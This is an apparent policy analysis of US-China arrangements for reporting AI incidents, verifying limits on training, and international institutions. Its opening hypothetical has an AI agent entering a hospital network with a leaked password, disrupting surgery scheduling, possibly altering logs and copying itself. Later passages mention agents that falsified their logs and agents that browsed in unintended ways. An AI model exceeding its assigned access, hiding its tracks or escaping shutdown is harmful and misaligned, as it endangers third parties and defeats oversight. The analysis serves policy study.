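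### A hypothetical break-in at a Chinese hospital

In a hypothetical case, an American company's AI agent is assigned to collect surgical equipment prices from suppliers' websites. It finds a working password that someone left online, enters the network of a hospital in Chengdu, and overloads the system that schedules operations. The hospital postpones surgery, but nobody is hurt.

1. Detection. The hospital notices first, because its schedule stops working. Its technicians see that the traffic comes from rented servers in the United States. The American company may notice nothing for days, since the agent logged in with a valid password. If the agent has altered the hospital's logs, the technicians may mistake it for an ordinary criminal or an intelligence service.

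2. The company's report. An engineer eventually connects the agent's records with the hospital. The company's lawyers worry about lawsuits and want to be certain before they admit anything. The process can stop here if the law does not require a report, or if the report goes to an office that has no contact with the people who run the incident channel.

3. The threshold. An official in Washington has to decide whether the case is serious enough to report to Beijing. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the two sides would probably focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI attack that shuts down a hospital. Postponed operations might or might not qualify. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested a simpler trigger, unauthorised access by an autonomous agent in either country. The official could apply Triolo's test immediately,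 before anyone knew the extent of the damage, but it would produce many more messages.

4. The message. A useful first message would give the servers' addresses, the time the agent entered, the job it was supposed to do, and the time when the company will shut it down. It would also list what Washington does not yet know and say when the next message will come. It need not describe the weakness that caused the failure. Triolo thinks the channel's durability will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. The message could arrive too late if several departments have to approve it, or reach a Chinese finance official who does not know whom to tell.

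5. The reply. Beijing should confirm receipt and say whether the intrusion has stopped. It might stay silent, as it did after the balloon incident in 2023. It might also disbelieve the message, because a government whose spies had been caught could blame a faulty agent. Christopher LaRoche, whom The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes, finds it unclear how either government would convince the other that it was not under deliberate attack.

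Some of the message would be easy to confirm. If Washington says the agent will stop at three o'clock, the hospital can see whether it does. Stopping would not prove that the intrusion was an accident, but a spy agency pretending it was one would have to give up its access. Navies could similarly check the response to a complaint under the 1972 agreement. But if the agent has copied itself elsewhere, the company may promise to stop something it no longer controls.

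Some experts doubt that such a case could cause a crisis. Nonzero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem* quotes Shashank Joshi, the *Economist*'s Washington bureau chief, who thinks the United States is unlikely to wrongly blame China for a non-state attack on infrastructure. Even if it did, he expects retaliation would be limited. Nonzero objects that this assumes a leader who weighs evidence carefully. Joshi is probably right about an attack on a single hospital when tensions are low. A failure in a military network during a Taiwan crisis would be more dangerous. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that incidents affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both countries' leaders.

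### Why domestic reporting has to come first

Triolo argues that each country first needs a system requiring its major AI companies to report serious incidents, because a government cannot pass on a warning it has not received. Only then can the two countries agree on a threshold for telling each other. He suggests that technical staff in the existing AI safety institutes or new regulators could run the system. National law can also prevent a company's early report from being used against it in court.

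The United States has state rules on reporting AI incidents but no general national one. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent. The definition mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, though it includes some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The hospital case might fall outside it because nobody was hurt. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour limit. Neither law sets up a way for companies to report incidents to the Chinese government.

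China has faster rules for cyber incidents. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had to report serious incidents within one hour, and most other network operators within four. These rules mainly concern the operator of the damaged network, so Chinese officials would hear from the Chengdu hospital quickly, perhaps before the American company knew anything was wrong. The rules are less clearly suited to a Chinese company whose AI agent has caused trouble abroad.

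Such a case may already have occurred. Khaleej Times reports that in October a group of security researchers detected a "fleet" of agents linked to Tencent, a Chinese technology company, seeking information from a map app. Tencent said that some agents had browsed the web in unintended ways during tests of other developers' models, but that it found no evidence of deliberate targeting. Chan told the newspaper that Chinese labs are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation". If Chan is right, Beijing would need to penalise labs that fail to report incidents, as well as provide a reporting form.

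### What inspectors could check if there were limits on training

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, interviewed 18 experts and examined how governments might monitor work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. They say inspectors must check both that a country's declared work is what the country says it is and that the country has no undeclared data centres or hidden collections of chips.

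Their six "layers" of verification are security features inside chips, devices that read data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and ordinary intelligence work. Each is meant to provide evidence separately, so a country that defeated one might still be caught by another. The table combines these layers with methods from Scher and Thiergart.

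| Method | What it could show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Whether declared chips stay where they should | Usable now, if governments allow access |
| Chips report their own location | Roughly where each chip is | Proposal: needs chips that resist tampering |
| Satellite images | Where large data centres are | Usable now, but only as a supplement |
| Power meters and other sensors | Whether declared work fits the total activity | Proposal: needs new sensors and analysis |
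| Devices that read traffic between chips | Whether a cluster ran only its declared work | Proposal: needs development and testing |
| Records of training runs, partly repeated by inspectors | Whether the records are true | Proposal: needs a computing centre that both sides trust |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Almost any violation | Usable now, but reliability is uncertain |
| National intelligence | Almost any violation | In use, but hard to show to others |

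Inspectors could check records of training runs somewhat like financial accounts, by looking for computing time that is unexplained. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a data centre has 10,000 chips, which gives it 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can confirm how 7 million of those were used, 200,000 remain unexplained, which is too few to hide a forbidden training run that needs 5 million. But 25 such data centres could supply the 5 million between them if they could train one model together over long distances. Scher and Thiergart expect this technique to improve, so they think inspectors may have to monitor fairly small sites.

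One simple proposal is for inspectors to divide chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside. Each group could still answer users' questions in text but could not usefully join a large training run. This would need only minor changes to existing equipment and would not require anyone to see a company's code.

A large data centre is hard to conceal because it needs a great deal of electricity and cooling. But inspectors may not be able to tell from power use alone whether the centre is training a new model or serving customers, particularly if the operator wants to mislead them.

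Counting China's chips is also becoming harder for Washington. Chinese companies are trying to build their own, as Bessent said in the interview reported by The Straits Times. If they succeed, American sales records will miss much of China's supply, and inspectors would need access to Chinese chip factories.

In 2025, Baker and colleagues thought the staff-based methods could offer some assurance with little preparation, but that governments could probably evade the technical ones until research had made substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart thought most methods were years from use, though one type of device for monitoring chips might take less than two years to design and test, and could then be added to existing chips. They still considered a near-term agreement possible if governments gave inspectors much greater physical access. That would make the transparency-security trade-off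 severe again, because the inspectors would be inside a rival's most valuable data centres.

Even perfect inspections would not show whether the limit itself made sense. Baker and colleagues note that proving a model used fewer than a certain number of operations does not prove that it is safe. Better methods also let developers get more capable models from the same computing power, so a fixed cap becomes less restrictive each year. Limiting the pace of AI progress would also require a way to measure it. The blogger Zvi reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and has published its own figures. A rival could not confirm those figures without access to the models.

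### How long a verified pause could last

Gan's model of a mutual pause also shows how the need for monitoring changes over time. In the model, one country is six months behind the other. Both stop improving their AI models but continue safety research, while each country's computing power doubles every six months.

Growth in computing power gradually weakens the agreement. If the follower starts cheating on the first day, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it waits a year, it has more computing power and needs only 8.6 months, and after two years it needs 5.7. The visible gap stays the same, but the leader has less time to discover the cheating and respond.

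Gan then asks when cheating pays. In the example, mutual compliance is worth 2.5 to each country before the cost of monitoring, a race is worth 1.0, and cheating without a response is worth 3.2. Suppose monitoring produces a finding at an average rate of *m* a month while someone is cheating, and the other side has *w* months to respond. The chance that the cheater escapes is e^(−*mw*), so complying is at least as good as cheating if

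2.5 ≥ 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) + 3.2 × e^(−mw)

Rearranging gives *mw* ≥ 0.383, so *m* must rise as *w* shrinks. But each country loses 27 × *m* to monitoring and gains only 1.5 from avoiding the race, so neither will accept an *m* above about 0.056. The minimum *m* reaches this limit when *w* falls to 6.89 months, 18.9 months into the pause.

| Month of the pause | Time to respond | Monitoring needed | Most that each side would accept |
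|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 0.056 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 0.056 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 0.056 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.056 |

Changing the assumptions moves the date a good deal.

- If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation can last until month 31.8. If it costs twice as much, the pause cannot begin.
- If both countries also commit to the same safety research and can verify it, cooperation becomes more valuable and can last until month 25.5.
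- If the leader needs two months to restart its own programme, the date falls to month 10.9. It falls equally far if computing power doubles every three months.
- If the two countries are equal in capability and computing power, and a secret lead of 12 months would be decisive, cooperation can last until month 12.4. If a lead of six months would be enough, the pause cannot begin.

The dates and the payoffs behind them are illustrative. The model treats catching up with the paused leader as decisive. In the main example, a follower that cheated from the start would overtake the leader during a 36-month pause, but the leader would still reach top expert ability first after restarting. If only finishing first matters, this cheating would achieve little.

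The standard of detection is also low. At the start, the minimum monitoring catches only about 32 percent of cheaters in time. That is enough to make cheating unprofitable on average, but a government that feared a permanent defeat would want better odds. Under Gan's formula, catching 90 percent would require an *m* of about 0.19, more than three times what either country would accept in the example.

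In Gan's model, a pause that lets computing power grow becomes harder to police, even if everyone complies, because the time to respond shrinks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a US-China pause of five years, far longer than any of these examples allow. The response time shrinks in the model only because computing power grows, so a pause that also froze the number of chips would keep it from shrinking. Inspectors already know how to count chips, but a freeze would also restrict ordinary AI services, and both governments would find that much harder to accept than a ban on a few large training runs.

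The United States could also try to gain more time to respond by increasing its lead. Qian, a researcher on Chinese AI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would make them comfortable with slowing down, and writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that nobody seemed to have a clear answer. China would also have to accept staying behind for as long as the pause lasted, and it has refused to accept that with nuclear weapons.

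## Could a narrow understanding last without broader institutions?

Few analysts who write about US-China talks on AI oppose them. They disagree about what the talks should achieve. Some want the two governments only to compare safety methods, and some would let them talk freely but sign no limits. Others think a narrow understanding will fail without much closer relations between the two countries, or without inspectors.

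### Comparing notes

MacCarthy and Schonander want government specialists from both countries to meet regularly and share how they test for a short list of dangers: help with cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could wreck critical infrastructure. The two sides would not trade concessions. The talks would leave out chip exports and Chinese access to restricted American models, and they would not press China to stop publishing its model weights. Red lines could come later, after regular contact had built some trust.

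Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls a similar approach "AI safety in parallel". He expects each government to make its own AI safer for fear of an accident, whatever the other does. AI safety is a hard, changing problem, so he doubts anyone would solve it as a half-hearted concession to a rival. Talks on this basis need no enforcement, because neither side has promised the other anything. They may also calm the race a little, since leaders who know nothing about the other side's testing tend to assume the worst.

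A method that makes a model safer can also make it more capable. Sheehan would probably share a method, even with an adversary, if it made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody can yet measure safety that way, but officials would have to make this kind of judgement about each exchange.

This approach is weak because talks reveal little about conduct. Sheehan says that a conversation often shows whether officials have thought seriously about a risk, which helps the other side predict what they will do. But Soviet biologists understood anthrax well while secretly making weapons from it. Each government would also stop at the level of safety that suited it, even if its failures could hurt the other. Sheehan accepts that parallel effort may not be enough.

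Parallel exchange seems right for testing methods but too weak for the incident channel. A warning system is useful only if each side expects the other to send warnings, and that requires a promise. MacCarthy and Schonander partly accept this, because they suggest "perhaps" adding a commitment to get in touch when something urgent happens between meetings. They think Paul Triolo's idea of agreed red lines on hacking, biosecurity and military escalation is too ambitious for now.

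### Talking without signing limits

The R Street Institute fears that useful talks will lead to binding limits, which would hold back only the side that obeyed them. It cites the naval treaties and the Biological Weapons Convention as historical evidence. It also dislikes having the Treasury in charge, because finance ministries may want measurable commitments that look good after a summit. But it supports crisis channels and voluntary norms.

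Dodge and Hochberg give the strongest reason to expect a one-sided result. American law would make American companies obey a treaty, whereas the Chinese Communist Party could decide whether Chinese companies did. This difference is real, but the party could also force companies to obey, so the outcome depends on what Beijing wants.

A duty to report accidents avoids most of this problem. An American company doesn't fall behind its Chinese competitors by reporting a break-in. If China never reported anything, Washington could stop reporting too and would have lost little. There is therefore a strong case against signing limits on training, but only a weak one against the sort of arrangement announced in September.

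Dodge and Hochberg reject AI arms control, partly because nobody can inspect software properly, and would rather deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud computing and trained people. They cite estimates of five to ten years for the half-life of the West's advantage in these inputs, in a section that they say Claude, an AI model, largely wrote. But denial is also hard to verify. They describe how badly the export controls leak, citing a Reuters review that found at least 11 Chinese entities seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services.

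McGuire differs from them because he wants an agreement eventually. He thinks China will not accept or keep one while it believes it can catch up, and he puts the American lead at only eight months. He prefers "maximum pressure", which means closing the gaps in the export controls until the lead grows to 18 or 24 months, to letting China catch up and hoping for good behaviour or waiting for a disaster to frighten Beijing. He expects that Beijing would then fear American AI enough to accept limits on its own models in exchange for modest limits on American ones. Beijing would comply because superior American models could catch it cheating.

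### Does the American lead help?

SALT suggests that McGuire has this backwards, since the Soviet Union became interested in missile limits only as it caught up with the United States. McGuire could answer that the Soviet Union could reach parity by building more missiles, whereas China depends on American computing power. But with a two-year lead, the United States would also have less reason to accept limits on itself, and better models would not get its inspectors into Chinese data centres.

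Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP, in an article published by The Straits Times, that Trump's confidence in being ahead in AI "gives him more leeway" to approve discussions with China. But he called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

These views are compatible because they concern different kinds of agreement. A leader who feels ahead can talk at little risk, but a country that is behind will resist a rule that keeps it behind. In the Cold War, parity likewise mattered for SALT's ceilings but not for the hotline or the test ban.

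*US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, by Lin, quotes analysts who expect Chinese models to fall further behind in the near term, although Huawei's chips may make up part of the shortage by 2027. If the gap widens, limits on frontier training will probably become harder to negotiate next year, but an incident channel should be no harder to run.

A lead could still cause friction in the channel. The companies with the most capable agents probably have the most accidents to report, and most of the known cases in 2026 involved American companies. Washington might send Beijing many embarrassing messages and receive few in return. The naval agreement of 1972 was easier to sustain because each side had ships that the other could harass. The imbalance in AI accidents may not last, since Chinese companies are deploying agents too, and Bessent has complained about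 Chinese models being used in cyberattacks.

### Closer ties

Robert Wright, who writes the NonZero newsletter, doubts that narrow deals between hostile powers will be enough. In *The coming US-China rapprochement*, he argues that AI threats cross borders so easily that the two countries will have to coordinate their policies in more and more detail. He thinks this requires deep economic, cultural and scientific ties. Through such ties, each side would also learn about the other informally, adding to what it learns through formal agreements, which he calls "organic transparency".

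This idea suits AI better than it suited missiles. Satellites can't show what happens inside a laboratory, but people who work there, or who know those who do, might notice a dangerous project. A defector, for example, described the Soviet biological weapons programme.

The record gives less support to the idea that closer ties make governments keep their promises. The United States and the Soviet Union had few economic ties, yet they kept several agreements for years. The American and Chinese economies were closely linked in 2015, but trade also gave Chinese hackers more companies worth stealing from, and China's promise on commercial hacking broke down.

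Rivalry also makes contact look suspicious. In November 2026 Jensen Huang briefly lost his job as head of the chip company Nvidia over a relationship with a suspected Chinese agent. After that scandal, few American companies will want to be seen welcoming Chinese engineers into their laboratories. Wright admits that sustaining even the official dialogue is "a big if".

### An agency with inspectors

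Wright also reports that Jeremie Harris, an AI policy analyst known as a China hawk, has begun to favour a treaty. Harris thinks that powerful models need long safety checks before release, but that the United States can't risk the delay if China uses it to race ahead. He therefore thinks Washington needs either an enforceable treaty or a campaign of "sub-threshold warfare" (hostile acts short of open war) to disrupt Chinese AI development. He concedes that verifying a treaty would be "very hard".

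*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a four-part plan for the institutions that serious limits might need. Its models are the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most countries have promised not to build nuclear weapons.

- National rules: companies would tell their government before any training run above a set size, and might later need permission. Auditors would check how large data centres used their chips. In 2024 the usual threshold was 10^26 calculations.
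- An International AI Agency: it would bring the national rules into line with each other and monitor whether countries enforced them. Like the IAEA, it would also spread the benefits of the technology.
- A Secure Chips Agreement: only countries whose rules the agency had certified could import the most advanced chips. Each chip would have its own number in a registry, and auditors would check a random sample.
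- An allied partnership: the United States, its allies and private companies would carry out the largest training runs together, at sites with strict security. Agreements with adversaries would come only in its last phase.

The plan relies on control of the chip supply. Belfield points out that many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies, while each product on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's export control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. His main assumption is that the best models will keep needing enormous computing power. He thinks the case for these institutions would be much weaker if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, changed that.

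Political conditions have become less favorable to the plan since he wrote it. It was partly based on an American executive order that Trump revoked in January 2025. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. In July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Dodge and Hochberg call an attempt to let Beijing set the rules. Each government seems willing to consider an international body mainly if it expects to lead it.

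The incentive is also weaker for China than for most countries. Belfield's agreement would build on the export controls that Beijing wants to end, and it would reward compliance with chips that Chinese companies are trying to replace. Dodge and Hochberg warn that after Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953, which led to the IAEA, some of the technology and training that countries received for peaceful purposes ended up in weapons programmes. An AI agency that had to share benefits would run a similar risk.

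Belfield expects his institutions to take years or decades, as the nuclear ones did. The IAEA opened in 1957 but began wide inspections only after the NPT came into force in 1970. That pace is far too slow if the main danger comes from models that companies will train in the next few years.

### Which jobs need an institution

Two governments can do most of an institution's jobs themselves, including inspection. Under START, Americans and Russians inspected each other's missiles without an international agency.

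| Job | How Washington and Moscow did it | Could Washington and Beijing do it alone for AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Defining terms | Treaty texts and later agreed statements | Yes |
| Keeping records | Written notices through the risk reduction centres | Yes |
| Hearing complaints | The Standing Consultative Commission and the naval reviews | Yes, but they have announced no such body |
| Checking compliance | Satellites, then each other's inspectors | For incident notices, partly. For limits on training, only with access that neither now allows |
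| Binding third parties | The NPT and groups of exporting countries | No |

The two governments could start from existing work on definitions. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay by Charlie Andrade, points to an international standards committee where American and Chinese engineers draft common terms for AI. Andrade argues that companies can avoid a tariff by rerouting goods, but have no similar way around an agreed method of measuring a model. They could still ignore the method, since most such standards are voluntary.

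Keeping records and handling complaints requires little more than staff and a routine. If the two sides had agreed on a page of text after the Shenzhen meeting, nobody would have had to guess from a television interview what Xi had accepted. A small committee could meet twice a year to ask why one side had failed to report an accident. The governments could create this committee with an exchange of letters, and it would probably do more for the incident channel than any global body could.

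An international agency might make inspections more acceptable, because the inspectors would not all work for the rival. But they would still be citizens of some country. The CIA penetrated UN inspection teams in Iraq, so Beijing would not assume that international inspectors would keep its secrets safe.

Two governments that agree with each other still have limited power over other countries. The best precedent for rivals creating a broad institution together is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In August 1967, five years after the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow presented identical drafts of the treaty because neither wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons. They still needed those countries to agree. The non-nuclear states asked for help with civilian nuclear power and a promise of disarmament talks, and India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

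How soon Washington and Beijing need help from others depends on the risk. They can warn each other of accidents indefinitely without it. They can also do a good deal against misuse by terrorists while nearly all frontier models come from the two countries. Andrade counts perhaps two dozen organisations at the frontier, few enough that the two governments could summon the head of each one. The governments will have less control once a developer in a third country can train an equally dangerous model, or once somebody publishes one. Even an international agency could not recall published copies. It could only persuade other countries to guard whatever a criminal would need next, such as laboratories that make DNA to order.

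Limits on training would involve other countries from the start. The most advanced chips come from factories in Taiwan that use Dutch machines. In The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*, one analyst estimates that data centres outside China supply about 30 percent of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies. Inspectors who visited only American and Chinese sites could miss all of it. Taiwan's role would be awkward because Beijing keeps it out of most international bodies, but the IAEA already inspects Taiwanese nuclear plants under a special arrangement.

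A narrow understanding on incidents can last without a broader institution if the two governments create a modest institution of their own. An understanding on misuse can probably last a few years without a broader institution, but an understanding on frontier training cannot. The arrangement of September 2026 may still not survive the next few years, because even a well-designed channel can fail under political pressure.

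### A Taiwan crisis

China would very probably suspend the AI dialogue in a serious dispute over Taiwan. This is the safest of these predictions, because China has stopped many kinds of talks over American arms sales to Taiwan and visits there. The exchange on Taiwan at Shenzhen was fairly mild. Xi told Trump that the United States should "do the right thing", and Trump said that the United States does not support Taiwanese independence, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

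The incident channel might do better than the dialogue if the dispute were only political. When China cut off military talks in August 2022, it also suspended talks on climate change and drugs. Economic talks were not on its list, though, and the AI dialogue may be protected from that kind of protest because it grew out of the trade talks and economic officials run it.

A blockade or an exchange of fire would be different. The Soviet navy kept up its yearly reviews with the Americans after the invasion of Afghanistan, but neither side considered Afghanistan part of its own territory. Nobody has seen how a US-China channel works when the two countries are fighting. The refusals of 2001 and 2023 suggest that it would fail, but any forecast for a war deserves little confidence.

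### Tighter chip controls

This test began on 19 November, the day of the Shenzhen meeting, when the new American rule on overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies took effect. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China". A person familiar with Moonshot's operations told Reuters that the gap between the company's major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing power.

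China's commerce ministry said the rule violated understandings between the two presidents and threatened countermeasures. But on 24 November it kept its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States on hold for another two months, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). China makes 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, so letting the pause lapse would have hurt the United States. Shortly afterwards, a Chinese airline agreed to buy 50 Boeing jets. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry, said in Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* that "we're having some patience" while the US government decides what it wants.

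Brezhnev overlooked the mining of Haiphong in 1972, when he had a treaty to gain. Xi similarly has a trade truce to protect, so the AI talks are moderately likely to survive the present controls, at least until the new year. The risk rises after that because the truce expires on 10 January and the minerals pause on 27 January. Some data centres that already serve Chinese companies also need American permission by 17 February to continue.

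Beijing might also find the AI talks a convenient target, because postponing a meeting would do China much less harm than cutting off minerals or cancelling aircraft orders. There is no evidence that this explains why nobody has reported the meeting planned for November, but the explanation would fit the way China has used military talks.

### An accident with two versions

In the spring of 2026, during American strikes on Iran, the US military had aircraft and troops ready to intercept and board a Chinese ship because of an intelligence report about its cargo. Shortly before the operation was due to start, officials examined the report more closely and found that an analyst had produced it with a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. The Slovenian news site 24ur, summarising CNN's original story, quotes one source who said the false report "almost started a war".

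That was one person's judgement, and the two countries might well have contained a clash over one ship. Biddle (2026) treats the episode as a real danger that the technology industry has neglected in favour of imaginary ones (*AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*). The episode also shows a gap in the Shenzhen assurance. Humans would have approved and carried out the operation, so it would have met every version of the rule about human involvement and still been a mistake caused by AI.

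If the troops had boarded the ship, Washington would have had to explain the error to a government whose vessel Americans had just seized. It is unclear whether the error would count as an AI incident. Stephen Wu, an investor, told AFP that the term could mean a stolen model, an AI-assisted intrusion or a market crash, but none of these covers a chatbot that misleads an intelligence analyst.

In past cases the two sides seldom agreed on blame. Washington and Beijing never settled who caused the EP-3 collision in 2001. The US and Soviet navies did better because both had photographs and logs. With AI, most of the evidence would be on the suspected side's computers, and the agents in the Hugging Face case falsified their logs.

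The first exchange over a contested AI incident therefore seems fairly unlikely to settle who was at fault. It is much harder to say whether the exchange would make a crisis worse. One side could still help by promptly telling the other that the activity had stopped, even if they disagreed about how it started.

### After Trump

The present arrangement depends heavily on Trump and Xi. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Xi will probably win a fourth term at a party congress in 2027, but Trump leaves office in January 2029. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, calls Trump "Xi's best option" because others in his administration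 are driving the tougher policies.

Cold War promises often outlasted the leaders who made them. The SALT II limits stayed in place after Carter lost to Reagan, who had campaigned against the treaty. But the most comparable evidence is discouraging. The AI dialogue that Biden and Xi arranged lapsed after one meeting, and Trump took 16 months to agree to another dialogue. Trump has not said whether he accepts the Lima pledge on nuclear weapons, and his successor could be just as silent about the Shenzhen assurance.

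The next president could also want more than Trump does. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, has called for a pause in advanced AI development, which would be easier to defend if China paused too. Other politicians want tighter controls on China and may see the dialogue as a favour to it. Republican losses in the midterms have already strengthened calls for a harder line, though Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told Global Times that the losses had not changed Trump's basic approach.

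The dialogue in its present form, with its presidential branding and dependence on Bessent, will probably not survive a change of administration. The incident channel has a better chance if it has become routine by then. The Standing Consultative Commission and the naval reviews continued under presidents of both parties, partly because career officials ran them and had regular business to do. A new president in January 2029 would find the channel much harder to drop if it had two years of messages behind it than if it were still only a promise on two official lists.
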